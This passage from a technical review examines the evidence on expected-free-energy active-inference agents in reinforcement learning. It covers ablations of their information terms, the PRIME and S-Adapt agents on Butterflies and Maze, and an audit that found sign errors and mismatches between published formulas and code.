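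This ablation is much stronger evidence for the information terms than the earlier comparisons by Millidge and by Fountas and colleagues, in which agents scored about the same with and without them. The reward in those tasks guided the agents from the start. But the ablation removes the agent's only deliberate reason to explore, and the agent doesn't add random noise to its actions. The result shows that this planner needs some form of exploration, and many other forms would probably have helped too.

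### How well does the lead hold up?

Nuijten and de Vries chose their tests before the runs but changed the measure afterwards. They had planned to count successes in the tenth episode. On the pendulum and cart-pole, a success meant spending at least 80% of the last 100 steps in the goal region. On the other two tasks, the agent only had to reach the region once. They switched to measuring time in the goal region after finding that random actions meet the acrobot criterion in most episodes.

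They report both measures. By the original count, the EFE agent succeeded with all ten seeds on all four tasks. PETS with the tuned bonus succeeded with three seeds on the pendulum, six on the mountain car, nine on the acrobot and three on the cart-pole. After ten more seeds each on the mountain car and the acrobot, the EFE agent had succeeded with all 20 on both tasks, and PETS with 10 on the mountain car and 18 on the acrobot.

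The reason for the change was sound, and the new measure did not favor the EFE agent on every task. The EFE agent's lead over PETS with the bonus is significant by both measures only on the pendulum and cart-pole. On the acrobot it is significant only by time in the goal region, and on the mountain car only by success count.

Time in the goal region is a poor measure of success in the mountain car task. The region begins just below the hilltop, and the standard version of the task ends when the car reaches it. Nuijten and de Vries let the episode continue, so a car that passes the hilltop rolls down to the right edge of the track and stays there unless it drives back. A car taking random actions reaches the region in 72% of episodes and, because it can get stuck at the edge, spends 32% of all steps in the region.

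The EFE agent's 38% is hardly better, partly because it attempts a harder task. Its preference is strongest at the lower edge of the region, so it tries to stop on the slope instead of resting at the end of the track. Its score fell from 66% in the second episode to 38% in the tenth. It typically reached the goal within 284 steps of starting untrained, which is better evidence of exploration than its score.

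The lead also depends on the reward being sparse. When the reward rose steadily towards the goal, the EFE agent succeeded with all ten seeds on the pendulum and nine on the cart-pole, compared with six and seven for PETS. Neither difference is significant. The version without information terms succeeded with all ten seeds on both tasks, so adding those terms could not raise the number of successes.

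Nuijten and de Vries also varied the temperature τ, the exploration weight, on every task except the acrobot, using six seeds for each value. The table shows how many seeds succeeded by the original criteria.

| Task | τ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Mountain car | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cart-pole | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Any temperature from 0.1 to 1 worked with every seed. At 10, some agents kept exploring instead of holding the pole upright, as expected when an unfamiliar route is worth ten times as much. PETS was harder to tune because its best bonus weight varied by task: 10 on the pendulum, 1 on the mountain car, 0.1 on the acrobot and 0 on the cart-pole. With a weight of 1 or 10, it failed on the cart-pole with all six seeds tested.

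One likely reason is that disagreement is usually measured as the variance of the networks' predictions, so its size depends on the units of the quantities in each task. The EFE agent's information terms are based on the logarithm of the model's uncertainty relative to its noise, which keeps them in a similar range across tasks. This would be a practical advantage, but the two agents also differ in their models and planners, and PETS was not tested with the same fine range of weights.

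All four tasks are smooth, and the agent observes only two to six numbers in each. On the cart-pole with walls mentioned earlier, no method succeeded with any of six seeds. Rewarding an agent for gathering information helps little when its model cannot learn from the data. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues introduced R-AIF in 2024 for a more demanding setting, robot tasks with sparse rewards and camera images, but this comparison did not include it.

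The agent also receives the reward function at the start, which specifies which observations are good but not how to bring them about. PETS and MBPO received it too, so it doesn't explain the agent's lead over them. It does make the problem easier than in the work by Tschantz, Schneider and their colleagues, whose agents had to learn to predict the reward. In *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (2021), the agent learns its preferences from the sparse reward.

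### When information costs reward

Exploration takes time and can lead an agent into trouble, so information terms may also lower its score. The clearest example is the agent in Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), *AXIOM*, which learns simple video games from pixels in 10,000 steps without neural networks. One statistical mixture model groups the pixels into objects, and others sort the objects into types and describe how they move and interact. All of these models add components when something new appears. The agent plans with expected free energy, whose information term favors actions expected to reveal more about the parameters of the interaction model.

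Heins and colleagues ran the agent with and without this term on ten games, with ten seeds each. The average total reward was higher without it in eight games. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. The exceptions are Cross, where the score rose from −68 to −7 without the term, and Drive, where it rose from −49 to −32. The term helped most in Bounce, where the agent scored 27 with it and 8 without.

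Their explanation is that the term draws the agent to informative but penalized states. Cross and Drive were also the only games in which the full agent averaged below both deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. Without the information term, it beat both in these two games, and it had the higher average in nine of the ten games.

Differences in scoring partly explain the contrast with the pendulum. Heins and colleagues added up reward over all of training, so every penalty from exploring counted against the agent. Nuijten and de Vries scored only the tenth episode, when most of the exploring was over. The games also provide rewards and penalties often enough for an agent to learn without looking for them. An agent that has to perform well while it learns may do better without the information term, unless it needs that term to find the goal.

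### Is it EFE, or would any information bonus do?

In the study by Nuijten and de Vries, ambiguity is constant and the preference is the task reward, so expected free energy has the same form as an ordinary reward plus an exploration bonus. The theory justifies the bonus and gives it a unit, but we can't tell from the agent's behavior whether the bonus is there for that reason.

The study doesn't include an experiment that changes only the bonus while keeping the model and planner fixed, so it can't show whether this particular bonus is better than others. The closest comparison is PETS with a bonus, but it plans 25 steps ahead instead of 40 and retrains once per episode instead of every 100 steps. The cart-pole results suggest that such differences can have a large effect. The EFE agent without any information terms scored 89% on that task, while PETS, which also pursued reward alone, scored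 42%. Seeking information can't explain that gap, and it may explain only part of the gap on the pendulum and acrobot.

Other measures of information also helped. The disagreement bonus raised PETS from 0% to 27% on the pendulum and from 3% to 13% on the acrobot, and an agent using lautum information got the robot's ball to its target. The evidence therefore favors the simpler explanation that an agent facing a sparse reward needs to explore where its model is uncertain, and EFE is one good way to make it do this. EFE's most distinctive benefit in these experiments is that one setting worked across several tasks.

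These experiments also don't test EFE's reward for information about the hidden state, the part that matters most in a partly hidden world. The agents of Tschantz and colleagues and of Schneider and colleagues observed the full state, apart from details such as the ball's spin in the real-robot experiment. Nuijten and de Vries's agent has to infer its state from noisy observations, but its planning cost rewards only information about the weights. Unlike an agent in the two-room grid, none of these agents had to look for something hidden.

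*JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that could provide such a test. In its version of Pong, an agent moves a bat to catch a falling ball, using either four noisy measurements or an image. The main experiments leave out the information term because the agent knows how the game works and has nothing to gain by exploring. The image-based agent was still very sensitive to noise in its images. In the hardest scenario, with 16 × 16 images, it caught 83% of the balls when the images were clean and 10% when random black and white pixels covered 5% of each image.

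Kaul and colleagues used the information term in one demonstration, in which hidden friction slowed the bat. As the agent played, its estimate of the friction moved from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35. They take this as a sign that the agent is driven to learn about its environment. But the agent has to move the bat to catch the ball, and any movement reveals the friction, so an agent without the information term might have learned it just as quickly. They plan to add separate bands of high and low friction, which would be a better test if the agent had to leave its usual path to learn about some of them.

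## Does an expected-free-energy agent with no goal seek control?

In most of the tests so far, the preference prior specified the goal. The pendulum agent swung the pole upright because its prior gave an upright pole the highest probability. This shows that the planner can reach a goal someone chose, but not that expected free energy (EFE) itself leads an agent to control its surroundings. A better test is to make the preference prior flat, so that the agent prefers every observation equally.

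### What a flat preference leaves

If the prior is flat over |O| possible observations, each has a probability of 1/|O|. The preference cost is then ln |O| whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice between plans. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) uses this to prove that the plan with the lowest EFE is the one with the highest expected information. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) likewise lists pure information seeking as a special case of EFE.

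In the earlier example of staying or looking, a flat prior over the blank image and the two glimpses gives both plans a preference cost of ln 3 = 1.10 nats. Looking brings 0.37 nats of information, so its EFE is 0.73 and the agent looks. A second look brings only 0.15 nats. If the object never moves, the information from further looks shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually has no reason to prefer either plan.

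*Active inference* (2019) tested an agent with flat preferences, meaning it favored no outcome, on a frozen lake of nine cells. The agent knew which two cells held the goal and the hole, but not which was which. It scored 50 out of 100, while an agent with ordinary preferences scored 99.9. Falling into the hole reveals where the goal is, so both outcomes are equally informative, and the agent with flat preferences reached each about half the time. According to the paper, an agent like this should stop behaving purposefully once it has learned the layout. In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), where the agent did have preferences, the information it expected to gain fell sharply after about 80 trials, and from then on its behavior depended mainly on its preferences.

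Information about a moving object doesn't run out in this way. In the four-cell example, only the watcher keeps gaining information, so an agent with flat preferences should leave the particle moving. Seeing the whole state doesn't make the agent seek control either, because the information gained from each observation then equals the entropy of the agent's prediction, which in effect rewards the agent for randomness.

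Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, is more optimistic, arguing that EFE without preferences is closely related to empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will observe. By choosing its actions, an agent chooses how the states it can control will change. If it makes those states informative about its observations, its actions also become informative about those observations.

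This argument works only for the states an agent can control. The watcher's observations carry 2 bits about the particle's position, but its actions don't affect where the particle goes, so its empowerment over the particle is zero. Kiefer also cites a result from *Sophisticated Inference* that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. A flat preference doesn't make all plans equally risky, because risk is then ln |O| minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Plans with more varied outcomes therefore have lower risk.

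### PRIME's reward

In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed an agent called PRIME that has flat preferences but should still calm its surroundings once it has learned how they work. Its ideal objective is

U = I(θ; S′) − λ · E[H(S′ | θ)].

The first term is the information that the next state S′ would give about the parameters θ of the environment's dynamics. The second penalizes the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew θ. PRIME leaves out EFE's reward for information about the state, which in a fully visible world would reward noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar call the penalty "our addition" because the usual EFE has no such term.

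The two changes reverse the agent's incentive. Suppose a butterfly moves in one of four directions or stays put, each with probability 1/5. Once the agent knows this rule, the butterfly's next position has an entropy of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats. With flat preferences, the usual EFE rewards the agent by that amount at every step for each butterfly left flying. With λ at 0.5, PRIME's objective penalizes it by 0.8 nats instead, so the agent has a reason to catch the butterfly.

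The program uses simpler quantities. To estimate information, it counts how often the agent has taken an action in a given situation. After N earlier tries, the bonus is

0.405 · tanh²(1/√(N + 1)).

The bonus is 0.235 for something the agent has never done, 0.038 after nine tries and 0.004 after 99. Its justification is a known chain of inequalities in which the inverse of a count is an upper bound on information gain, so a large bonus doesn't guarantee that there is much to learn.

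For noise, PRIME estimates how much the outcomes of the same action vary. It measures this variation in predicted future reward, in learned features of the next state and in the raw observation, and keeps the largest of the three figures. A gate then subtracts half of the novelty expected over the next four steps, so that the agent isn't penalized for passing through a noisy place on the way to somewhere new. If V is the noise and N₄ the novelty ahead, the penalty is

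0.5 · ln(1 + max(0, V − 0.5 · N₄) / 0.5).

When a reward depends on what the agent has learned, it normally changes during training, and so does the policy's objective. PRIME keeps everything that defines the reward fixed for a set window of training, then updates it all at once. Within a window, the reward for a given state and action stays the same, and each ideal update of the value function reduces its largest error by at least 10%. This guarantee does not cover the change from one window to the next.

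Furutanpey and Dustdar also prove, under assumptions they do not show to hold for the neural networks, that the information term fades as the agent learns, until only the noise penalty is left. On this account, an agent first seeks surprise and later avoids it, without being told when to switch.

### Butterflies and Maze

Hugessen and colleagues designed the two tests to favor opposite motives. In Butterflies, six targets move at random on a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent removes one by landing on it. In Maze, nothing else moves, and the agent has to find its way to a flag. Episodes last 100 steps, and the agent sees the whole grid.

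PRIME used the same settings in both environments. It trained for 250,000 steps on Butterflies and 200,000 on Maze, with 15 random seeds each. The baselines included SMiRL and two curiosity methods. One, "Disagreement", rewards ensemble disagreement, as described earlier. The other, random network distillation (RND), rewards an agent for observations on which a network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed random network. The prediction tends to fail when the observation is unfamiliar. A final agent trained on the task score itself. In the table, "best" means the highest average over 20 consecutive episodes.

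| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best on Butterflies | Best success rate on Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | not reported | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 1% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 79% |
| PRIME with one network | 3.29 | 4.78 | 70% |
| PRIME without the gate | 3.34 | 4.93 | 73% |
| Trained on task score | 4.11 | 5.66 | 93% |

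PRIME did well in both environments, but so did RND, a plain novelty reward with no penalty for noise. RND caught slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME and was more reliable in the maze. SMiRL failed in the maze, and Disagreement caught fewer butterflies than random actions did. The baselines ran with their published settings, whereas Furutanpey and Dustdar chose PRIME's settings with these two tests in mind.

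PRIME's success in the maze didn't last, and by the end of training it reached the flag in 4% of episodes. The other agents without a task reward declined too, while the agent trained on the task score kept reaching the flag in the 14 runs where it had found it. The decline is expected with a flat preference, because once the agent knows the maze, it values the flag no more than any other cell. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the agent at its peak if it will later be trained on a task.

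### Why did PRIME catch butterflies?

PRIME also measures information by the disagreement among five networks that predict future reward. All five learn to evaluate the same policy, so they came to agree almost perfectly. On Butterflies, their disagreement fell from about 6 × 10⁻⁴ early in training to 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the end, and on Maze it ended near 10⁻⁷. The program uses either this disagreement or the count bonus, whichever is larger, and the count bonus ended thousands of times larger. Performance must therefore drop with one network for some other reason, perhaps less stable value estimates.

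The program counts how often the agent has tried each combination of position, action and number of butterflies still alive. The grid has 100 cells and the agent has five actions, so every catch moves it to a different set of 500 combinations. Few episodes get down to the last butterflies, so those sets stay unfamiliar the longest. A combination the agent has never tried brings almost 60 times as much reward as one it has tried 99 times.

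Butterflies move the same way whether two or five are left, so an agent that understood the rule would learn almost nothing about the dynamics by crossing the grid again after a catch. The count still registers each crossing as new. Including the number of living butterflies gave the agent something close to a goal. Furutanpey and Dustdar themselves call the agent a "novelty-seeker" on this test and attribute most of its motive to the falling number of butterflies.

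The noise penalty was probably too small to matter much. Late in training, the noise estimate averaged 0.0023 and the novelty bonus 0.0060. At those values, half the novelty over the next four steps is 0.011, which is more than the noise, so the gate removes the penalty entirely. It did so in about 70% of training batches. Without the gate, the penalty always applies, so if the penalty were why the agent caught butterflies, removing the gate should have led it to catch more. It caught slightly fewer, though the difference isn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

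Neither ablation removed the penalty or took the number of living butterflies out of the count. Either change would have tested the explanation directly.

PRIME did more than retreat to a quiet region. It caught about one more butterfly per episode than a policy that goes to the center and waits (3.47 against 2.45), and each catch permanently removed a source of randomness. But this reduction in randomness looks like a side effect of seeking new combinations. The evidence that the agent chased butterflies is also weak. Late in training, its average distance from the nearest butterfly was 4.05 cells, which Furutanpey and Dustdar describe as close pursuit. But the average would also be about 4 cells if the agent and three butterflies were placed at random on the grid.

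Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that neither environment tests whether the agent avoids noise, since butterflies never return after a catch. They also argue that PRIME avoids the dark-room problem because it has no incentive to seek out predictable states as such. That may be true while there is something to learn. Afterwards, by their own result, the agent receives zero reward in a quiet place and negative reward in a noisy one. In a world as fully visible as this one, the agent can't escape the noise by walking away, but in the two-room grid it could go to the empty room. A fair test would need a lasting source of noise that the agent can leave or switch off.

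### Choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise

S-Adapt, the agent that Hugessen and colleagues built, doesn't use EFE. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses whether the agent will seek or avoid surprise. The algorithm tracks each option's average score and adds a bonus for the one it has tried less often. The score is the measure of control described earlier, the relative difference in entropy from a random agent. The policy receives the current choice as an input, so the same network can learn both behaviors.

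S-Adapt trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. In the maze, it settled on seeking surprise and consistently found the goal. On a 32 × 32 Butterflies grid, it settled on avoiding surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On the 10 × 10 grid, the size used for PRIME, seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount. S-Adapt settled on seeking surprise, which teaches an agent to leave butterflies alone. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that S-Adapt matched or beat the agent trained on the task score in all of these environments.

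No one has yet compared the two agents directly, and their published scores aren't comparable, because random actions caught most of the butterflies in the original 10 × 10 version but 2.29 out of six in Furutanpey and Dustdar's version. S-Adapt is also not evidence that a goalless agent develops control by itself, since its designers reward it for affecting entropy. Leaving the butterflies alone counts as control by that measure if it makes the world sufficiently less predictable than random behavior would.

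### Are flat preferences a fair test?

Supporters of active inference can object that no organism has flat preferences. Kiefer describes the preference prior as a model of the conditions an organism's body has to maintain, built into the agent instead of learned. In some versions of the theory, the preferences come from the same model the agent uses for prediction, with its own actions averaged out. Removing the preferences would remove part of what makes it an active-inference agent.

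Kiefer also criticizes earlier comparisons in which the agent saw the full state, because EFE's ambiguity term then has no effect. The same criticism applies to PRIME's tests.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* reports something close to the test this objection requires. Its agent has no built-in preference among states except to avoid running out of energy. It lives on a 5 × 5 grid with two food sources and can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. When it chose plans nearly at random, with a precision of 0.5, it visited both sources and survived for 539 steps on average. With a precision of 10, it spent 99.8% of its time at one source and survived for 4,883 steps.

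That preference also had to be strong enough. When death carried no penalty, agents with a precision below about 2.5 rated being nearly dead above being well fed. This is probably because EFE penalizes every step of life, even when all living states are equally good, and death ends those penalties. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proves a related result, that in deterministic worlds an EFE agent of this kind behaves like an ordinary agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

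The objection is therefore a reasonable defense of active inference as a theory of organisms, but it makes the preference the source of control. The surviving agent also controlled only its own energy. It stayed near the food and had no action that could make the supply more reliable.

An agent could instead start with flat preferences and develop its own, as Sajid, Tigas and colleagues proposed in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021). Their agent, Pepper, plans with EFE in a Dreamer-type world model. It keeps a count for each kind of state, starting at 1, and after every episode it increases the counts of the states it visited. With two kinds of state and a learning rate of 1, eight visits to one would raise the average preference for it from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent therefore comes to prefer familiar states, which leads it back to them.

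Pepper kept to a small area on a frozen lake that never changed. When the map changed every 20 steps, it explored widely, and when the map changed at every step, it went straight to one of two favorite places. In a three-dimensional room with colored floor tiles, it came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and if it started next to one, it stayed there. Pepper could move around in these worlds but could not stop them from changing, so the tests show its preferences but not whether it would have calmed its surroundings. Sajid and colleagues warn that a designer who specifies no reward gives up the main way to direct the agent, and they advise against using Pepper where directing it matters, as in self-driving cars.

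## What happens when the published agents are taken apart?

Most of what is known about the early deep active-inference agents comes from the people who built them. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) compared several papers with their code, then built a similar agent one part at a time. The code often computed something other than the published formulas. The new agent solved its task only when it pursued reward alone, but the information term that spoiled its performance had the wrong sign, so it penalized the agent for learning from an observation, which expected free energy (EFE) should reward.

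### Formulas and programs

Millidge's paper describes an agent that infers hidden states. The program has no encoder or decoder, so it has no belief about a hidden state for an observation to change. According to Champion and colleagues, the program instead uses the squared difference between the observation o and its prediction ô, summed over the agent's sensors:

Σᵢ (oᵢ − ôᵢ)²

Apart from a factor of two, this is the KL divergence between two Gaussians with a variance of 1, one centered on the observation and the other on the prediction. It measures prediction error, not the information the agent should expect to gain. In a model with fixed noise, that expected information may not even differ between plans. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that the information between Gaussian variables depends only on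 their covariances, so plans with the same covariances have the same expected information.

The published formula also adds the information term to −r in a score that the agent minimizes, so a surprising outcome counts against an action. Champion and colleagues do not report which sign the program uses. If it uses the published sign, Millidge's ablation removed a penalty for surprise and did not test a reward for information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) cites Millidge's 2020 work among the experiments in which the information term helped agents explore. The ablation doesn't support that reading with either sign, because removing the term made little difference.

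Van der Himst and Lanillos train their world model with a squared error in place of the KL divergence between the belief and the prediction that appears in variational free energy. They justify this by saying they use only the most likely state. Champion and colleagues object that the two quantities match only when both distributions have a variance of 1, and this agent's encoder outputs its own variances. Suppose the belief and the prediction have the same mean, but the belief has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction a standard deviation of 1. The squared error is zero, while the KL divergence is 1.8 nats. The squared error does not include the spread of the prediction, so this part of the loss does not train the model to estimate its uncertainty correctly.

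Ueltzhöffer set one latent number by hand, to the target position in the prior and to the sensed position in the posterior. Champion and colleagues accept the fixed prior, because designers may define the model as they like. The posterior, however, should approximate what Bayes' rule gives for that model, and fixing part of it probably makes the approximation worse. There is still a practical reason to fix it, since an encoder that learned the number might lower the free energy by inferring that the car was already at the target.

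This method also needs new hand-built preferences for every environment. Champion and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where the agent sees only an image and has to eat dots while avoiding ghosts. It is unclear which latent number should represent that goal. Specialists also disagree about what Ueltzhöffer's agent minimizes. Millidge's 2021 thesis describes its policy as optimized for expected free energy, but Champion and colleagues found only variational free energy, which matches Ueltzhöffer's own account.

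### The most complete agent

Champion and colleagues call the agent of Fountas and colleagues the most ambitious and complete of those they reviewed, and they question it in the most detail. Its formula for expected free energy gives the network's weights θ a probability distribution, but its training formula treats the same weights as fixed numbers. An agent can gain information about its weights only if it is uncertain about them, and the training formula contains no prior to specify that uncertainty.

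The derivation of the state-information term also assumes, without proof, that the hidden state does not depend on the weights once the plan is known. This is doubtful, since the weights determine where the model expects a plan to lead. Champion and colleagues derived a simpler version of the term without this assumption.

They then examined the program on GitHub as of June 6, 2022. One of the agent's authors had told them that the published experiments used a different program, so their findings may not apply to the published results. In the paper, the agent searches its tree during training and afterwards, but the released program searches only during tests. The paper's agent draws one action at a time, while the program takes the most-visited sequence of actions from the tree, deletes pairs that cancel out, such as left followed by right, and carries out the rest without planning again.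 This saves time, but someone has to tell the program which actions cancel out. The code for Animal-AI, the three-dimensional test, was missing.

The paper and the program use algebraically equal formulas for the precision of the transition model, although these are listed as a difference. The formula is a / (1 + exp(−(b − D)/c)) + d in the paper and a · (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−(D − b)/c))) + d in the program.

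Two other differences, both in the information terms, matter more. Information about the weights is a difference between two entropies, but according to Champion and colleagues, the program computes both from single predictions that it generates in the same way. If so, the two estimates have the same average, and their difference adds noise to the score but does not reward learning about the weights.

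The program also reverses the sign of the paper's term for information about the hidden state. In the earlier example of the 90% reliable glimpse, the paper's formula lowers the score for looking by 0.37 nats, but the program would raise it by the same amount.

### An agent built one part at a time

To find out which parts of such an agent work, Champion and colleagues built their own in stages. They tested it on dSprites, the sorting game that Fountas and colleagues had used. The agent has to push squares to the bottom-left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the reward is highest near the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative on the wrong side. If the shape has not crossed after 50 actions, the episode ends with a reward of −1.

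The first agent used an autoencoder to compress images. The second added a transition network, which completed the world model. Both learned to reconstruct images, and the second could also predict sequences of them. Because both agents acted at random, each collected a total reward of about −7,000 over 500,000 training iterations, while a standard DQN agent collected about 50,000.

The next version had a critic, which learned to estimate the long-term score of each action. Champion and colleagues tried five scores, four with some form of information term and one with reward alone. They combined each with three ways of choosing actions: always taking the best action, taking it but sometimes acting at random (ε-greedy), or sampling actions with probabilities that depended on their scores (softmax). The final version added a policy network, as in Millidge's agent, and they tried the same 15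 combinations.

Only two of the 30 agents solved the task. Both had a critic but no policy network, pursued reward alone, and chose actions by the best-action or ε-greedy method. Even the reward-only agent failed when it chose actions by softmax, and Champion and colleagues suggest that the scores were too similar for it to tell actions apart. Of the 15 agents with a policy network, 14 crashed when their loss stopped being a valid number, and the other did no better than random play.

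The information term can explain an agent's failure only if the agent worked without it. That was true only of the critic agents that used the best-action and ε-greedy methods, and all eight of those with an information term failed.

The successful agents' world models predicted image sequences less well than the model trained on random actions, probably because an agent that pursues reward sees less varied data. A reward for information should solve this kind of problem.

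The journal version, published in *Neural Computation* in November 2024, leaves out the policy network and adds two baselines, PPO and the actor-critic method A2C. The reward-only agent with the ε-greedy method outperformed all three baselines, including DQN, which had beaten it in 2023. The 2024 DQN was a standard implementation with default settings. The change in ranking illustrates how much such comparisons depend on the implementation. Neither version gives the number of training runs behind its scores.

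### Why did the agent keep choosing "down"?

The main EFE agent used the score

G = KL(predicted next state ‖ belief after the next image) − ψ · reward,

where ψ is the weight on the reward, normally 1. The agent minimizes G, so it does best when the next image agrees with its prediction. It soon chose "down" almost every time, while the reward-only agent kept using "left" and "right" to steer shapes to their corners.

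Champion and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. By repeating one action, the agent collects a lot of data about it and learns to predict its effects, which keeps the KL divergence small. "Down" is the best action to repeat because the shapes are split evenly between left and right, so pushing them straight down earns an average reward of zero. An agent that repeats any other action never reaches the bottom edge and ends up with −1. To check this, they gave each agent's transition network 5,000 state-action pairs. The EFE agent's network made confident predictions only for "down", while the reward-only agent's did so for every action.

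In another test, they trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added a fraction of the information term. Even 1% of the term sharply reduced the reward the agents collected.

The journal version instead increased the weight on the reward. It also tried a critic with more layers. The table gives the resulting scores, where 1 is about the best possible.

| Weight on reward | Original critic, reward only | Original critic, EFE | Deeper critic, reward only | Deeper critic, EFE |
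|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The original critic handled large rewards poorly, so even the reward-only agent got worse as the reward's weight increased. With the deeper critic, the EFE agent nearly solved the task once the weight reached 1,000, so its other parts worked and the information term caused the failure. Using 1% of the information term amounts to multiplying the reward by 100, so the term probably stops doing serious harm somewhere between a weight of 100 and 1,000. At the normal weight, the information term was so much larger than the reward that it might have caused trouble even with the correct sign.

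### Where the sign changed

EFE contains the average of

ln q(s | u) − ln q(s | o, u),

the log-probability of the state under the agent's prediction minus its log-probability after the observation. The average has to run over states and observations that belong together. After a glimpse that indicates left, for example, the object is on the left 90% of the time. The average is then 0.9 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.1 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.37 nats, which lowers the score for looking.

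Champion and colleagues replaced the belief after the observation with the encoder's output for the image that actually came next. They then averaged over states using the predicted probabilities, as if the image gave no information about the true state. In the example, this gives 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = +0.51 nats. The result is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the more an observation changes the agent's belief, the worse the score. Looking would score 1.2 + 0.51 = 1.71 instead of 0.83, so the agent would stay where it was, which scores 1.0. Millidge's published formula also adds a KL divergence of the same form.

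The other three scores with information terms were

G¹ = H(belief) − H(prediction) − ψ · reward

G² = H(prediction) − H(belief) − ψ · reward

G³ = KL(belief ‖ prediction) − ψ · reward,

where "belief" means the encoder's output after the next image. Only G¹ has the sign that the theory requires, because it falls when an observation removes uncertainty. G² and G³ both penalize information.

Champion and colleagues included G¹ as one of several minor variations, but it is the only one of their scores that resembles the reward for information in EFE. With G¹, the ε-greedy agent crashed after about 270,000 iterations, and the best-action agent also failed, although the reward-only agent succeeded when it chose the best action. These failures count against the term as they implemented it, but dSprites is a poor test of its benefits. Each observation includes three successive images, which show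 nearly everything that matters, so the agent has little to find out about the hidden state.

There is also some doubt about the printed equations. In the 2023 version, the agent picks the action with the highest G, although G is a cost. The journal version corrects this to the lowest G but still uses the highest when estimating the value of later actions. An agent that followed these equations literally would avoid reward. The reward-only agent succeeded, so the program presumably handles the direction correctly.

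### When the two beliefs disagree

Champion and colleagues also suspect a fault in the EFE formula that most deep agents use. They tested its information term in a small model that stored probabilities in tables instead of using neural networks. When they made the observations less informative, the term shrank, as it should. They then kept the observations nearly useless and moved the prior used to interpret them away from the agent's prediction. The term became strongly negative, then rose again as the prior and prediction moved closer together. An agent that maximized this term would have favored situations where its predictions and later beliefs agreed.

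The reason is that the term then contains two quantities:

(expected information) − (average KL divergence from the exact belief to the belief the agent used).

Suppose the agent predicts with probability 0.9 that the object is on the left, then looks through a broken sensor. Its belief should stay at 0.9. If it interprets the sensor using a separate fifty-fifty prior, its belief drops to 0.5. The expected information is zero and the second quantity is 0.37 nats, so the term is −0.37.

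Unlike a consistent Bayesian agent, whose prediction is its prior for the next observation, a deep agent can make this mistake. It uses one network to predict the next state and another to infer the state from the image, and training pushes their outputs toward agreement without guaranteeing it. Even an information term with the right sign can therefore mislead the agent if the encoder doesn't use the transition network's prediction.

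Champion and colleagues wanted to challenge the assumption that deep active inference is a solved problem, and their results refute it by showing that a plausible version of the formula can ruin an agent that otherwise works. In most of their agents the expected-information term was a penalty, so the results do not show that rewarding expected information is harmful. They left the published agents out of their comparisons because they judged them incomplete, restrictive in their assumptions or unable to handle images, so the results are not a failed replication of those agents either.

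They also acknowledge that Fountas and colleagues' agent solves dSprites. Its released program penalizes information about the state in the same way as G², so a reversed sign doesn't always prevent learning. The program also multiplies its preference term by ten and plans with tree search, and either could explain why the penalty did less harm there.

### How good is the evidence?

The table compares the main tests of agents based on free energy. "Audited" means Champion and colleagues examined the code, and a dash marks an unclear detail.

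| Agent | Environments | Training runs | Baselines | Result without the information term | Code and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ueltzhöffer | Mountain car | – | – | Never had one | Public, audited |
| Millidge | Cart-pole, acrobot, lunar lander | 20 | Q-learning, actor-critic, policy gradient | About the same | Public, audited |
| Van der Himst and Lanillos | Cart-pole | 10 | DQN | – | Public, audited |
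| Çatal and colleagues | Mountain car, car racing, wheeled robot | 10 on mountain car | DQN | Never had one | Obtained from the authors |
| Fountas and colleagues | dSprites, Animal-AI | – | Reward-only version | Same reward, less exploration | Public except Animal-AI, audited |
| Tschantz and colleagues | Mountain car, ball in cup, cheetah | – | SAC, variance bonus | Usually missed the goal on mountain car | – |
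| Mazzaglia and colleagues | Grids, Reacher | – | Dreamer, pixel-based agent | Never had one | – |
| Schneider and colleagues | Ball pushing, simulated and real | – | PETS, MBPO, SAC | Never found the target in simulation | Public |
| Malekzadeh and Plataniotis | Roboschool with hidden or noisy states | – | Other methods for partly hidden states | – | – |
| Fujii and Murata | Real robot arm | – | – | – | – |
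| Heins and colleagues | Ten simple games | 10 | BBF, DreamerV3 | Higher average in eight games | – |
| Champion and colleagues | dSprites | Not stated | DQN, PPO, A2C | Solved the task, but the term was mostly a penalty | Public |
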